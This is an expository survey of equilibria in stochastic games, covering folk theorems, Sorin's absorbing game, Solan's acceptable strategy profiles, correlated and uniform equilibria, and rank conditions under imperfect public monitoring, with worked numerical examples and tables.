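Full dimensionality guarantees that suitable vectors wⁱ exist. Fudenberg and Maskin show that the folk theorem can fail without it. Suppose three players each choose between A and B, and all get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently. But in any profile, at least two players choose the same action with probability 1/2 or more, and the third can match them and get at least 1/4. So no subgame perfect equilibrium gives the players less than 1/4, however patient they are. The players' interests are identical, so the others cannot reward a punisher without also rewarding the deviator. In a two-player game, the players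 can punish each other simultaneously and need no separate rewards.

According to Hörner and colleagues, Dutta also shows that a weaker condition, *payoff asymmetry*, is enough if the players can observe each other's mixed strategies. This condition requires only that each player's payoff be lower in their own punishment vector than in anyone else's.

Punishments may also require randomisation, which brings back the problem of detecting deviations. In repeated games, Fudenberg and Maskin make each punisher's later reward depend on the actions actually chosen, so that the punisher is indifferent among the actions in the mix. Marlats avoids the problem by assuming that pure strategies can hold each player to the min-max value.

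### An equilibrium of the two-state example

The feasible set in the two-state example is a quadrilateral with corners (1, 1), (2.8, 0.1), (1.5, 1.5) and (0.1, 2.8). Each player's min-max value is 1, so an equilibrium can use only the part where both players get at least 1. The side from LR to RR crosses this limit at the earlier mixture with payoffs (55/28, 1). By symmetry, the remaining region has corners

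(1, 1), (3/2, 3/2), (55/28, 1) and (1, 55/28).

The region covers 5/14 of the feasible area. It is two-dimensional and the game is irreducible, so Dutta's theorem applies to every vector in the region's interior.

To support (1.825, 1.15), the players can alternate between blocks of LR and blocks of RR that are three times as long. If anyone deviates, both players choose L forever. This punishment is an equilibrium for every δ because, as the min-max argument showed, a player whose opponent always chooses L never gets more than 1 at any stage, and gets exactly 1 by always choosing L. LL gives each player the min-max value, so no punishment can be more severe, and no rewards are necessary.

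Marlats warns that repeating each state's one-shot equilibrium is not always an equilibrium of a stochastic game. A player may accept a loss today to reach a state with higher payoffs. In the two-state example, LL yields 1 in both states, so moving to the other state brings no benefit.

A player who deviates from R to L gets 1 at that stage and at every later stage. Conforming is therefore optimal if the discounted payoff from the current stage onwards is at least 1 whenever the schedule prescribes R. When the schedule prescribes L to player 1, deviating to R gives 0 at once and 1 afterwards, which is even worse.

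Player 2's incentives determine how patient the players must be, because player 2 gets only about 0.1 per stage from LR. For different block lengths, the payoffs and the smallest discount factor that supports the schedule are as follows.

| LR stages per round | RR stages per round | Player 1's average | Player 2's average | Smallest δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 2.076 | 0.880 | none |
| 10 | 30 | 1.955 | 1.010 | 0.9988 |
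| 20 | 60 | 1.890 | 1.080 | 0.9945 |
| 50 | 150 | 1.851 | 1.122 | 0.9961 |
| 100 | 300 | 1.838 | 1.136 | 0.9977 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.826 | 1.149 | 0.9997 |

Very short blocks fail for every δ because, as shown earlier, play takes time to settle after each switch. With 5 LR stages per round, this reduces player 2's average to less than 1. Blocks of about 20 LR stages require the least patience. Longer blocks bring the averages closer to the target but require more patience.

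For very long blocks, we can ignore the time that play takes to settle. Let b be the number of LR stages per round and let x = δᵇ. At the start of an LR block, player 2 expects 0.1 per stage for b stages, then 1.5 for 3b stages, and so on. Conforming is worthwhile if

[0.1(1 − x) + 1.5(x − x⁴)] / (1 − x⁴) ≥ 1,

which holds when x is at least about 0.766. So 1/(1 − δ) must be at least about 3.7 times the length of the LR block. With growing blocks and δ = 0.999, player 2 would abandon the schedule by the time the LR blocks last 300 stages.

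Player 2's incentive to conform is weakest a few stages earlier, in state 2 with five RR stages left before the next LR block. Too little time remains to return to state 1 and collect many payoffs of 3. The thresholds in the table account for this.

The counting rule works for less patient players. If player 1 chooses L at every sixteenth visit to state 1, the long-run averages are exactly (1.825, 1.15), and the threat of LL is enough once δ reaches about 0.985. Player 2 is then most tempted to deviate in state 2 when the next visit to state 1 is the sixteenth. Player 2 gets 3 at each of the fifteen visits after that one, so player 2's low payoffs do not last long.

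### If the players know the last stage

All these equilibria depend on an infinite horizon. If the two-state game ends at a known stage, the player who acts last chooses L, because L gives that player a payoff of 1 and R gives 0. This holds in either state, whatever happened before, and both players get 1 at that stage. The choice one stage earlier therefore cannot change the last-stage payoffs, so the player who makes it also chooses L. The same argument applies to every earlier stage, so LL is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, however long the game lasts.

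Marlats shows that the folk theorem can fail in a finite game even if Dutta's assumptions hold and the players have several equilibria in each one-shot game. In the paper's example, the vector (4, 2.5) is feasible and individually rational. But if play starts in the better of the two states, every subgame perfect equilibrium gives the players (3, 2) at every stage except possibly the last.

Moving between states can also help players cooperate. Marlats gives another example with three states, each a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual defection pays each player 2, 1 or −2, depending on the state, and mutual cooperation always pays 4. Because defection is worse in some states than in others, the players can punish a deviator by letting play move to a state where mutual defection pays less. In a long enough finite game, they can cooperate at every stage except a fixed number near the end, so their average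 payoffs approach 4 as the game gets longer.

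## What can be shown when play may become irreversible?

Dutta's folk theorem requires that play can return to earlier states. If one choice can settle the game forever, the players cannot alternate between profiles afterwards, and a punishment may come too late. For games that allow such choices, Solan describes even the set of feasible and individually rational payoffs as an open problem. Weaker results hold for every finite stochastic game. The players can always secure roughly their min-max values with a fairly simple profile, and a mediator who sends private signals can always create an approximate equilibrium.

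### Sorin's game

Solan discusses a variant of a two-player game that Sylvain Sorin studied in 1986. Player 1 chooses T or B, and player 2 chooses L or R.

| | Player 2 chooses L | Player 2 chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses T | (1, 0), and play continues | (0, 1), and play continues |
| Player 1 chooses B | (0, 1) forever | (2, 0) forever |

After T, the players face the same choice again, but after B, play moves to an absorbing state where the payoffs in the table repeat forever. A stochastic game with only one non-absorbing state, like this one, is called an *absorbing game*.

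The min-max values are 2/3 for player 1 and 1/2 for player 2, for every discount factor. Player 2 can hold player 1 to 2/3 by choosing L with probability 2/3 at every stage. T then gives player 1 an expected 2/3 per stage, and B gives 2 · 1/3 = 2/3.

Player 1 can hold player 2 to 1/2 by choosing B with probability (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) at every stage. Half of the expected discounted weight then falls on the stages before B, and half on the stages from B onward. If player 2 always chooses R, they get 1 at each stage before B and 0 from then on, and if they always choose L, these payoffs are reversed. Player 2 therefore gets 1/2 in both cases, and also from any mixture.

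These two strategies also form the only equilibrium of the discounted game, with payoffs (2/3, 1/2). Player 2 gets an average of 1/3 before B, because R has probability 1/3, and an average of 2/3 from B onwards, because L has probability 2/3. Each average has weight 1/2, so player 2's payoff is 1/2.

The probability of B shrinks in proportion to 1 − δ, as in the critical case of the switching example. Player 2's payoff therefore depends on whether the strategies change with the discount factor.

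| Profile | Weight on stages before B | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium for δ, evaluated at δ | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| The same profile, kept fixed as patience grows | tends to 0 | 2/3 | tends to 2/3 |
| Limit of the equilibria as δ → 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

In the limit profile, player 1 always chooses T, so player 2 gets 1/3 forever, which is less than the min-max value. The limit of a sequence of equilibria therefore need not be an equilibrium.

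The correct value for the fixed profile is 2/3, although Solan's preprint gives 1/3 here too. If player 1 chooses B with the same positive probability at every stage, B eventually occurs with probability one, and player 2 chooses L at that stage with probability 2/3. In this game, greater patience raises player 2's payoff from a fixed equilibrium profile.

Still, Solan rightly warns that a fixed equilibrium profile can become unacceptable. Suppose player 2 gets 3 instead of 1 after (T, R), which makes player 2's min-max value 3/4. In equilibrium, player 2 still chooses L with probability 2/3, and player 1 chooses B with probability 3(1 − δ)/(4 − 3δ). If the players keep these strategies as they become more patient, player 2's payoff falls from 3/4 to 2/3.

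A fixed profile may also stop being an equilibrium as δ rises. In the original table, the equilibrium for δ = 0.9 has player 1 choose B with probability 1/11. If δ rises to 0.99 and neither player changes strategy, player 2 gets about 0.64 but could get about 0.91 by always choosing L.

### Equilibrium payoffs without discounting

With long-run average payoffs, the equilibria of Sorin's game are different. As long as player 1 chooses T, the players' stage payoffs add to 1, but their min-max values add to 7/6. If player 1 chose T forever with positive probability, some player would eventually gain by deviating. So in equilibrium, with probability one, player 1 eventually chooses B.

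Let y be the probability that player 2 chooses L at the stage when B occurs. The average payoffs are then (2(1 − y), y). Both players get at least their min-max values only if y is between 1/2 and 2/3, so every equilibrium payoff lies on the line segment from (1, 1/2) to (2/3, 2/3). The discounted equilibrium payoff, (2/3, 1/2), is not on this segment, even though it is the same for every δ. Sorin found the same in his original game, where all discounted equilibria give one payoff vector and no undiscounted equilibrium gives that vector, even approximately.

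The players can get close to every point on the segment. Player 2 chooses L with probability y at every stage, and player 1 chooses B with a very small probability η. Player 1 cannot gain by deviating, because B gives 2(1 − y) whenever it happens, and choosing T forever gives y, which is no more than 2(1 − y). Player 2 would like to choose L more often, so player 1 tracks the frequency of L. If it is clearly above y, player 1 switches to a strategy that holds player 2 to about 1/2. When η is small enough, player 1 will probably notice a significant deviation before B occurs.

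For any margin of error, there is a single such profile from which no player can gain more than that margin by deviating, for all δ close enough to 1. Its payoffs are near the segment, although the only exact equilibrium of each discounted game has payoffs (2/3, 1/2). Allowing small gains from deviation can therefore change the set of payoffs considerably, even when the players are very patient.

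### Acceptable strategy profiles

Equilibria are hard to construct in these games, so Solan first studies a weaker condition. Given a number wᵢ(s) for every player i and every initial state s, a strategy profile is *w-acceptable* if there is a δ₀ < 1 such that, for every discount factor δ ≥ δ₀ and every initial state s, each player i has a discounted payoff of at least wᵢ(s). The same strategies must therefore work for all sufficiently patient players.

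Let vᵢ(s) be the limit of player i's min-max value as δ tends to 1. A profile is *min-max ε-acceptable* if it is acceptable for wᵢ(s) = vᵢ(s) − ε. In Sorin's game, the equilibrium for δ = 0.9 is min-max ε-acceptable for every ε > 0, because its payoffs tend to (2/3, 2/3). The limit profile is not acceptable when ε is below 1/6.

Solan proves two theorems for every finite stochastic game and every ε > 0:

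- There is a min-max ε-acceptable strategy profile in which each player's strategy needs an automaton with at most |S| × |I| internal states.
- There is a min-max ε-acceptable correlated strategy that is stationary.

The theorems do not require the achievable set of strategy profiles to be convex. In the earlier game with the absorbing states X, Y and Z, the players cannot reach an even mixture of X and Y, but they can reach X with certainty, which gives both more than their min-max values.

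Some games have even simpler profiles. For a single decision maker, Blackwell's theorem provides a pure stationary one. Earlier work by Solan implies that every absorbing game has a stationary min-max ε-acceptable profile. Solan leaves open whether every stochastic game has such a profile. For profiles that use finite automata, it does not matter whether acceptability refers to discounted payoffs, long finite games or long-run averages, because the frequencies converge.

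### One-shot games built from min-max values

Solan starts from a min-max ε-acceptable profile that he and Nicolas Vieille constructed in 2002. Solan and Vieille adapted a method that Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman developed in 1981 for two-player zero-sum games. In that method, a player acts as if they had a certain discount factor and adjusts it in response to past payoffs. Solan and Vieille's profile depends on the history in a complicated way, so Solan replaces it with a simpler one that lowers the payoffs by at most a small amount.

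The proof uses a one-shot game for each state s. The players choose an action profile a once, and player i's payoff is the expected min-max value at the next state,

Σ q(s′ | s, a) · vᵢ(s′), with the sum over s′.

Every equilibrium of this one-shot game gives player i at least vᵢ(s). If an equilibrium gave less, the other players could play their parts of it for one stage and punish player i from the next state onwards. This would hold player i below vᵢ(s) in the long run, contradicting the definition of vᵢ(s).

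In Sorin's game, T leads back to a state with min-max values (2/3, 1/2), while B leads to values of (0, 1) or (2, 0). In every equilibrium of the one-shot game, player 1 always chooses T, and player 2 chooses L with probability at least 2/3. If L were less likely, player 1 would prefer B, and if player 1 chose B with positive probability, player 2 would always choose L.

After every history, Solan and Vieille's profile is within ε of an equilibrium of the current state's one-shot game. It has a frequency vector and gives each player i a long-run average payoff of at least vᵢ(s) − ε from the current state s. A player's expected min-max value never falls by more than ε as play moves between states.

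### Dividing the states

Solan then looks for communicating sets that play never leaves under equilibria of the one-shot games, and in which each player has the same min-max value in every state. The largest such sets do not overlap. From any state outside them, the players can reach one of them by playing equilibria of the one-shot games, and their expected min-max values do not fall on the way.

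A set C has *type A* if, after some history, play under the Solan–Vieille profile stays in C forever with a probability that does not vanish as ε tends to 0. It has *type B* if play is certain to leave C in this limit. In Sorin's game, each state forms a set of its own. The two absorbing states have type A because play cannot leave them. The initial state has type B because staying there would give the players a total of 1, which is less than the sum of their min-max values.

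### Sets where play can stay

Suppose C has type A. If play may stay in C forever, then after some histories the probability of ever leaving is below ε. Solan takes the continuation of the Solan–Vieille profile after such a history. He calls a pair (s, a) an *exit* if playing a in s leads out of C with positive probability. He sets the probability of every exit to 0 and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

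Deleting the exits changes the payoffs very little. Let Q be the smallest probability with which any exit takes play out of C. Each time the players choose an exit, play leaves C with probability at least Q, so the probability that they ever choose one is at most ε/Q. Until they do, play is the same under the original and modified strategies. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, each player's payoff therefore changes by at most 2ε/Q. For Q = 1/10 and ε = 1/1,000, the change is at most 0.02. The game determines Q, so the bound tends to 0 as ε does.

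Deleting exits may turn independent choices into correlated ones. Suppose two players each choose B with probability 1/10 and A otherwise, and only (B, B) is an exit. After the deletion, (A, A) has probability 9/11, while (A, B) and (B, A) have probability 1/11 each. Two players who randomise independently cannot produce these probabilities, because if both sometimes choose B, they must sometimes choose it together.

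The convex-hull theorem still applies because it covers correlated strategies. We can treat C as a smaller game in which the players may use only action profiles that keep play in C. The frequency vector of the modified strategy is then a weighted average of the vectors of pure stationary profiles. The players can get at least the corresponding payoffs, up to a small error, by using the switching construction described earlier with at most |I| profiles.

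If the players have to count stages to switch profiles at the same time, they may need larger automata than Solan's bound allows.

### Sets that play must leave

The players need to leave a set of type B without lowering anyone's expected min-max value. Under the Solan–Vieille profile, they do so according to some distribution over exits, and Solan constructs a simpler profile with the same distribution.

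He first shows that a single player can control each relevant exit. The Solan–Vieille profile stays close to equilibria that never leave C, so any exit (s, a) can have only a small probability under it. At least one player must then play their part of a rarely. If all of this player's other actions also produced exits, the players would almost always leave through one of those, and (s, a) would have no weight in the limit. So for each exit that keeps positive weight, some player has another action that keeps play in C.

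The players then rotate among at most |I| exits. They travel to the state of the first exit, where the player who controls it chooses, with small probability, the action for leaving and otherwise the action for staying. If play stays in C, they travel to the state of the next exit, and so on. All players can see when play reaches these states, so they stay coordinated.

Solan uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that suitable probabilities exist. We can also write them down. Suppose that exit k should be the first exit the players choose with probability βₖ. Pick a small number c > 0, and let the responsible player choose exit k with probability

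cβₖ / (1 − c(β₁ + … + βₖ₋₁))

when its turn comes. In each rotation, exit k then comes first with probability cβₖ, so the overall proportions are right. If the players choose an exit but play happens to stay in C, they start the rotation again.

In Sorin's game, both exits require player 1 to choose B, so player 1 can avoid them by choosing T. Suppose the players want to leave through (B, L) with probability 0.6 and (B, R) with probability 0.4. With c = 0.05, player 2 alternates between L and R, and player 1 chooses B with probability 0.03 when player 2 chooses L and about 0.0206 when player 2 chooses R. The average payoffs are 2 · 0.4 = 0.8 and 0.6, which exceed the players' min-max values. Each player needs only two internal states to play this way.

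### From the parts to a complete profile

The players use one-shot equilibria outside the communicating sets, the exit rotation in sets of type B, and the switching construction in sets of type A. Play eventually reaches a set of type A. Otherwise, it would stay forever among the sets of type B and the states outside all the sets. These states would then contain another communicating set with the required properties, or one that extends a listed set, which is impossible because the list contains all the largest sets.

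No player's expected min-max value falls as play moves to a set of type A. Once play arrives, each player gets at least the min-max value there, up to a small error. Player i's payoff from the initial state s₁ is therefore at least vᵢ(s₁) − ε if the errors in each step are small enough.

For the second theorem, a joint draw at every stage replaces the rotation. In sets of type A, stationary correlated strategies can approximate the required frequencies because the states communicate. In sets of type B, the draw usually selects an action profile that keeps play moving within the set and occasionally selects an exit. In Sorin's game, the draw could select (B, L) with probability 0.006, (B, R) with probability 0.004, and otherwise T with L or R. This also gives payoffs of 0.8 and 0.6.

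The construction requires computing the min-max values first, and Solan noted in 2018 that no efficient algorithm for this was known. In October 2026, OpenAI published quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games, listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). Their running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial. In computer science, these names usually refer to two-player games where the players move one at a time, so the result may not cover min-max values when players act simultaneously.

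### Why an acceptable profile is not an equilibrium

Acceptability does not take deviations into account. In the rotation for Sorin's game, player 1 knows that player 2 chooses R at every second stage. Player 1 can choose B at the first of these stages and get 2 instead of 0.8, while player 2 gets 0. Player 2 cannot respond, because play is already in an absorbing state.

A stronger condition rules out such deviations. Solan calls a profile σ *ε-individually rational* if, after every history that ends in a state s, and for every action aᵢ of every player i,

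Σ q(s′ | s, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) · vᵢ(s′) ≤ (player i's payoff from continuing with σ) + ε.

Here σ₋ᵢ stands for the other players' choices at that stage. The left side is what player i can expect from choosing aᵢ if the others punish from the next stage on. The rotation violates the condition because the left side for B is 2 when player 2 is about to choose R.

Solan modifies the construction so that the condition holds. The players stay close to equilibria of the one-shot games even while they travel within a set, and exits are departures from these equilibria. In Sorin's game, player 2 then chooses L with probability 2/3 at every stage and player 1 chooses B with a small probability η, which gives payoffs of (2/3, 2/3). Player 1 no longer knows when player 2 will choose R, so B is worth 2/3 to player 1 at every stage.

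This profile is still not an equilibrium, because player 2 could always choose L and get 1 when B occurs. As with the randomised profiles discussed earlier, no single action reveals the deviation, so player 1 cannot start the punishment at the next stage, which the inequality requires.

### Correlated equilibrium

A mediator can solve this problem. Before each stage, the mediator draws an action for each player and recommends it to that player privately. After the stage, the mediator announces all the recommendations, so the players can see whether anyone ignored a recommendation and punish that player from then on. If nobody gains by ignoring a recommendation, the result is an *extensive-form correlated equilibrium*.

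Suppose the mediator in Sorin's game recommends L with probability 2/3 and, independently, B with probability η. Consider player 2 after a recommendation of R. Obeying gives 0 if B occurs now and 2/3 otherwise. Choosing L gives 1 if B occurs now, but only about 1/2 otherwise, because player 1 starts the punishment. Obeying is better if

(2/3)(1 − η) > η + (1/2)(1 − η),

which holds when η is below 1/7. Player 2 clearly has no reason to ignore a recommendation of L. Player 1 gets 2/3 from B at any stage, and at most 2/3 after ignoring a recommendation of B, so player 1 cannot gain either. The mediator therefore replaces the statistical test that the players needed when they were on their own.

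A 2001 paper by Solan gives general conditions for such a conversion. The limiting payoffs of the profile must exist after every history, and no player may gain more than ε from an action that triggers punishment. The 2002 profile of Solan and Vieille meets both conditions in every finite stochastic game, so every such game has an extensive-form correlated ε-equilibrium. Solan's modified construction also meets them, with much simpler strategies.

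According to Solan, Neyman used the 2002 result to prove in 2012 that every game in continuous time, where players can change their actions at any moment, has a uniform equilibrium without a mediator. *Stochastic Games with General Payoff Functions* extends acceptable profiles and extensive-form correlated equilibria to games in which payoffs can depend on the infinite course of play in much more general ways than an average.

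Proving that equilibria exist is harder when the mediator has less influence. In a *normal-form* correlated equilibrium, each player receives a single private signal before play begins. Eilon Solan and Rakesh Vohra proved in 2002 that every absorbing game has an approximate equilibrium of this kind. *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure* (2025) lists this among the results that nobody has been able to extend to all stochastic games. In another kind of equilibrium, the players receive only a public signal at every stage. Munk and Solan prove in *Sunspot Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Two-Dimensions Quitting Absorbing Games* that two classes of absorbing games, with any number of players, have approximate equilibria of this second kind.

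### Uniform equilibrium without a mediator

A vector w is a *uniform equilibrium payoff* if, for every ε > 0, there is a single strategy profile that, for all δ close enough to 1, gives payoffs within ε of w and lets no player gain more than ε by deviating. A stronger definition also requires this in all sufficiently long finite games. In Sorin's game, the uniform equilibrium payoffs form the segment from (1, 1/2) to (2/3, 2/3).

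Mertens and Neyman proved in 1981 that every finite two-player zero-sum stochastic game has a uniform value. Vrieze and Thuijsman proved in 1989 that two-player absorbing games have uniform equilibria even when the games are not zero-sum. Solan extended this result to three-player absorbing games in 1999, and Vieille extended it to all finite two-player stochastic games in 2000. Uniform equilibria also exist for any number of players in games with perfect information, where the players never act simultaneously.

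With three players, stationary strategies may not be enough even for an approximate equilibrium. In 1997, János Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze published a quitting game in which the payoffs are 0 until somebody quits. If only one player quits, the payoffs from then on are as follows:

| Who quits | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Player 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Player 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

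If two players quit together, each of the three players gets 0 or 1, depending on which two quit. If all three quit together, they all get 0.

Suppose first that all three players quit with small, constant probabilities. Quitting immediately gives a player about 1, so a player who is indifferent between quitting and waiting must get about 1 overall. But the payoffs almost always add up to 4, so the players cannot all get 1. If only one or two players ever quit, somebody can gain by changing their behaviour. Flesch and his colleagues show that this is also true when the quitting probabilities are larger.

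The game does have an equilibrium in which the players take turns. Player 1 quits with probability 1/2 at stage 1, player 2 at stage 2 and player 3 at stage 3, and the cycle then repeats. Players 1, 2 and 3 end up quitting with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, so the expected payoffs are (1, 2, 1). At stage 1, player 1 is indifferent between quitting and continuing because both give an expected payoff of 1. If player 1 continues, player 2 faces the same situation at stage 2, so the same argument applies to each player in turn.

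Here the frequency vector determines the payoffs but not the order in which the players may quit. All the long-run weight is on the absorbing states, with shares 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. If the players instead quit with small constant probabilities in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, the frequencies and payoffs would be almost the same. But player 2 would then expect a payoff of about 2 and would get only about 1 by quitting, so player 2 would rather wait.

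Uniform equilibria matter partly because players may not know each other's time preferences exactly. In *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, Neyman (2026) allows each player to value a stream of payoffs with any weights that add up to 1 and never increase over time. If a finite game has a uniform equilibrium payoff, then for every ε the combinations of players' time preferences can be divided into finitely many groups, with a single strategy profile that is an ε-equilibrium for every combination in a group. Neyman proves a stronger result when the players have a mediator. In every finite game, the approximate equilibrium can then change gradually as the preferences change.

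Nobody knows whether every finite stochastic game with three or more players has a uniform equilibrium. Neyman calls this a foundational open problem. On the online list *Open Problems*, he offers a meal in any restaurant in the world for a solution, plus travel costs if the answer is yes. Solan offers 100 dollars there for settling whether every quitting game has a uniform equilibrium.

In stopping games, a related class, more is also known about small numbers of players than large ones. Each player decides when to stop a random process, and the payoffs depend on when the first stop occurs and who stops. *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration* (2026) proves that every such game with three players has an ε-equilibrium, provided the expected payoffs are well defined. The result extends to any number of players if their observations include fresh continuous randomness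 at every stage. Without that assumption, the case of four or more players is open.

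## What changes when actions or states are poorly observed, or states rarely change?

In Dutta's folk theorem, every player sees every action, so they notice a deviation at once. If actions are hidden, a payoff vector can be feasible and individually rational even though the players have no incentive to follow the play that produces it.

### Hidden actions in the two-state example

In the original version of the two-state example, by Hörner and colleagues, the players see the state but not each other's actions. Suppose we keep that assumption but change the transitions so that play leaves the current state with probability 1/2 whatever the players do. If both players always choose R, play spends half the time in each state, and each player still gets 1.5 on average.

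But player 1 can now choose L in state 1 without risk. L's payoff is 1 higher than R's, the next state has the same distribution under both actions, and player 2 never learns which one player 1 chose. The same is true of player 2 in state 2. So both players always choose L, and (1, 1) is the only payoff vector of a *perfect public equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, strategies depend only on what everyone has seen, and they form a Nash equilibrium after every public history.

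With the original transitions, the next state gives information about player 1's action, because play stays in state 1 with probability 9/10 after R and 1/10 after L. Suppose player 1's total future payoff is higher by D if play stays in state 1 than if it moves. Switching from R to L gains 1 now but lowers the expected future payoff by 0.8D, so player 1 is willing to choose R if D is at least 1.25. In general, D must be at least 1 divided by the gap between the two probabilities of staying. Unless the gap is zero, very patient players can provide this reward by changing later average payoffs only slightly.

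### Rank conditions

Two folk theorems published in 2011, one by Hörner and colleagues and one by Fudenberg and Yamamoto, extend Dutta's result to *imperfect public monitoring*. After each stage, the players see the next state t and a public signal y, which have joint probability q(t, y | s, a) given the current state s and action profile a.

For player i in state s, form a matrix Πᵢ with one row for each of player i's actions and one column for each pair (t, y). The entries are the probabilities of the pairs, given how the others play. The two-state example has no signals beyond the state, so player 1's matrix in state 1 has two columns:

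| Player 1's action | Next state is 1 | Next state is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| L | 1/10 | 9/10 |
| R | 9/10 | 1/10 |

An action profile has *individual full rank* for player i if Πᵢ has rank |Aᵢ|, the number of player i's actions. The rows are then linearly independent, so no action produces the same distribution as a mixture of the others. The matrix above has rank 2, but its rank would be 1 if L and R had the same transition probabilities.

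A profile has *pairwise full rank* for players i and j if the matrix that stacks Πᵢ on top of Πⱼ has rank |Aᵢ| + |Aⱼ| − 1. The rank cannot be higher, because the distribution under the profile itself is a mixture of player i's rows and also a mixture of player j's rows. The condition lets the players statistically distinguish i's deviations from j's. They can then punish one player by shifting payoff to the other, instead of lowering everyone's payoff.

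Hörner and colleagues assume that every pure action profile has individual full rank for every player in every state, and that for each state and each pair of players, some profile has pairwise full rank. If, in addition, the feasible set and the min-max values do not depend on the initial state, and the feasible and individually rational set has nonempty interior, then the set of perfect public equilibrium payoffs converges to the entire feasible and individually rational set as δ tends to 1. In the two-state example, the limit is the same region as with visible actions.

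### An optimisation for each direction

The theorem follows from a more general method, which also works when the rank conditions fail. Choose a vector λ that gives each player's payoff a weight. (It has nothing to do with discounting.) The method finds the largest weighted sum λ · v that equilibrium incentives allow. The variables are a payoff vector v, an action profile for each state, which may be mixed, and a vector x(s, t, y) for each current state, next state and signal. They must satisfy two kinds of constraints:

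- **Incentives:** in every state s, the chosen profile is a Nash equilibrium with payoff v of the one-shot game with payoffs u(s, a) + Σ q(t, y | s, a) · x(s, t, y), where the sum is over all pairs (t, y).
- **Cycles:** for every cycle of distinct states, including a single state that leads back to itself, the sum of λ · x along the cycle is at most 0, whatever the signals.

The vector x(s, t, y) is the change in the players' total future payoffs after the stage. If w is the continuation payoff, measured as an average, then x = (w − v) · δ/(1 − δ). The optimisation does not involve δ.

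A repeated game has only one state, so the only cycle leads from that state to itself, and the constraint is λ · x ≤ 0. In a stochastic game, a move to a better state may raise every player's future payoff, so λ · x can be positive for that move. But the players lose this advantage when they return to the earlier state, so the constraint applies to whole cycles.

Let k(λ) be the supremum of λ · v. Hörner and colleagues define H as the set of payoff vectors v with λ · v ≤ k(λ) for every λ. If H has a nonempty interior and the limiting set of equilibrium payoffs is the same from every initial state, then that set is H.

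In the two-state example with λ = (1, 1), the aim is to maximise total payoff. If both players choose R, the following values of x support v = (1.5, 1.5).

| Current state | Next state | x for player 1 | x for player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.625 | −1.625 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.375 | −0.375 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.375 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 2 | −1.625 | 1.625 |

In state 1, player 1 gets a payoff of 0 + 0.9 · 1.625 + 0.1 · 0.375 = 1.5 from R and 1 + 0.1 · 1.625 + 0.9 · 0.375 = 1.5 from L, so player 1 is willing to choose R. The two players' changes add up to 0 in every row, so the cycle constraints hold too. No total above 3 is feasible, so k(λ) = 3.

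The state-action frequencies set an upper limit on k(λ). Take the incentive equation for v in each state and average it, with weights from the invariant distribution of the chosen profile. The result is

λ · v = λ · g(ρ) + (the average of λ · x over all moves),

where g(ρ) is the payoff vector from the frequency formula. In the long run, play enters every state as often as it leaves, so the moves can be grouped into cycles, and the last term is at most 0. An equilibrium therefore cannot give a higher weighted payoff than the best feasible frequencies. It may give a lower one if the necessary values of x violate the cycle constraints.

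Hörner and colleagues illustrate such a loss with two political parties that alternate in power. The party in power either honours a fixed tax rate or confiscates all output. Each household lives for one stage and produces only if it expects the party to honour the tax often enough. Nobody sees the party's choice, but honouring the tax makes the party more likely to stay in power.

Suppose the tax rate is 1/2, production costs households 1/4 of what they produce, and a party that confiscates stays in power with probability 0.3. The formulas then give these limits for very patient parties.

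| Probability of staying in power after honouring the tax | Highest feasible payoff for one party | Highest equilibrium payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.477 | 0.417 |
| 0.8 | 0.457 | 0.300 |
| 0.7 | 0.438 | 0.125 |
| 0.65 | 0.429 | 0 |

A party honours the tax only if losing power carries a penalty, but it sometimes loses power by chance even after honouring the tax. As the chances of losing power with and without honouring the tax get closer, the penalty must grow, and honest parties suffer it too. At 0.65, the penalty cancels the whole benefit of cooperation, although honouring the tax still more than doubles the chance of staying in power.

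### Incentives until the state returns

Fudenberg and Yamamoto divide the game at the stages when play returns to its current state s. Let T be the random number of stages until the next return. The players follow a stationary profile until then, and afterwards they receive a continuation payoff w that depends on the public history h since they were last in s:

v = (1 − δ) · E[ Σₙ δⁿ⁻¹ u(sₙ, aₙ) ] + E[ δᵀ w(h) ], with the sum over n = 1, …, T.

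To give player i incentives in some state s′ on the way back to s, the construction uses a path from s′ to s that can occur whatever player i does. If play follows exactly this path, player i's continuation payoff on return includes a bonus or penalty that depends on the signals and makes player i indifferent among all actions in s′. The irreducibility condition ensures that play returns to s within |S| stages with at least some fixed probability. The bonuses and penalties therefore need only be proportional to 1 − δ, which keeps the continuation payoffs within the target set when the players are patient.

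Players who treat each state as a separate repeated game ignore how their actions affect the next state. Fudenberg and Yamamoto give an example in which one action in state 1 pays 1 and leads to state 2, which pays 0. The other action pays 0 and leads to state 3, which pays 3. Both states 2 and 3 lead back to state 1. A player who considers state 1 alone chooses the first action and averages 1/2, although the second action gives an average of 3/2.

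The bonus depends on signals along a particular path, so the signals must reveal deviations even when the next state is known. Hörner and colleagues require less, because they also let the next state serve as evidence of deviations.

| | Hörner and colleagues | Fudenberg and Yamamoto |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a deviation | Next state and signal together | Signal, given a particular move between states |
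| Where the rank conditions must hold | In every state | Along some path between every two states |
| How the proof tracks incentives | Over long blocks of fixed length | Until the state returns |
| If the rank conditions fail | The optimisation can still give the limiting set | No description of the limiting set |

In the two-state example with hidden actions, the state is the only signal. Given a particular move, each player's matrix has only one column, so it cannot have rank 2. Fudenberg and Yamamoto's conditions therefore fail, while those of Hörner and colleagues hold. However, the return method, unlike the block method, describes equilibrium payoffs exactly for any fixed δ.

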